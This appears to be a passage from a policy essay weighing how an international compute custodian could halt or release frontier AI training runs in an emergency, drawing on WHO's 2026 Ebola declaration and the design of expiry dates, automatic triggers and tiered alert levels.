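The 2026 Ebola declaration is the best precedent for letting the head of a secretariat act before anyone else has agreed, but it was an easy case. Tedros, WHO's Director-General, consulted both affected governments first, and WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) thanks them for their frankness about the risk. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) explains that if an affected government and the Director-General do not agree within 48 hours, the question goes through the expert committee. Nobody knows whether Tedros would have moved as fast if a government had objected, as the government of a halted AI company probably would.

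Legal authority is also not enough. The regulations already offered this route in 2014, and Chan did not take it. She and Tedros were both in their second and last terms, so hopes of reappointment do not explain the difference. More cooperative governments probably help explain it, and the criticism WHO received for its delay in 2014 may too.

Emergency powers could be less dangerous for halting a training run than for most other purposes, because laboratories save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, stopping 16,000 of them for 72 hours would cost about $2.3 million, a small sum for a company training frontier models. The delay could matter more than the money if a competitor kept training. A director-general who favored that competitor could issue one 72-hour halt after another, so the treaty would need to forbid a second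 halt on the same evidence.

Acting first also changes the decision that later reviewers face. The experts who met on 19 May 2026 could have disagreed with Tedros only by saying that the emergency he had declared was not one. Similarly, a council reviewing a halt would have to take responsibility for restarting a run that the custodian's own staff had called dangerous. If a director-general instead released compute to a government, the council would have nothing to reverse once the job had finished.

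### Expiry dates and decisions made in advance

An expiry date limits how long one person's decision can last. The WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records that the committee met again on 18 August, just before that deadline. The draft US-China agreement limits its Director-General's emergency changes to thirty days without the council's approval. Even with an expiry date, one side can still gain from delay. If a halt lapses after 72 hours unless the council confirms it, the company's government has a reason to keep the council from meeting. The company's rivals have that reason if the halt instead lasts until the council overturns it.

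States could also settle the hardest questions before any emergency. For example, chips might stop automatically, without a meeting, once a run exceeded its licensed compute by 10%. That would be fast, but it would give power to whoever controlled the measurements, and a state that learned to falsify them could finish a run before anyone else knew a decision was needed.

Agreed criteria save less time when somebody has to interpret them. The International Health Regulations already defined an emergency in January 2020, but the experts still split over whether the outbreak in Wuhan was one. A rule that a run must stop if the model becomes "dangerous" would probably lead to the same disagreement.

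The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel suggested a different remedy, an alert level below a full emergency. WHO could declare only a full emergency, which gave its officials a reason to wait. When governments amended the regulations in 2024, they added a higher level, the pandemic emergency, but no lower one. A compute custodian could have milder powers from the start, such as slowing a run and sending inspectors before stopping it. Officials would probably use a mild power sooner, but a laboratory that noticed its chips slowing down would be warned and could copy its model elsewhere.

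Each government could hold a sealed code for emergency releases. The code would unlock a fixed amount of computing once, without anyone's permission, and its use would alert all the other governments. This would protect a country whose rival refused to sign a release during a war. But a government that planned to leave the treaty anyway would have no reason to save its code for an emergency.
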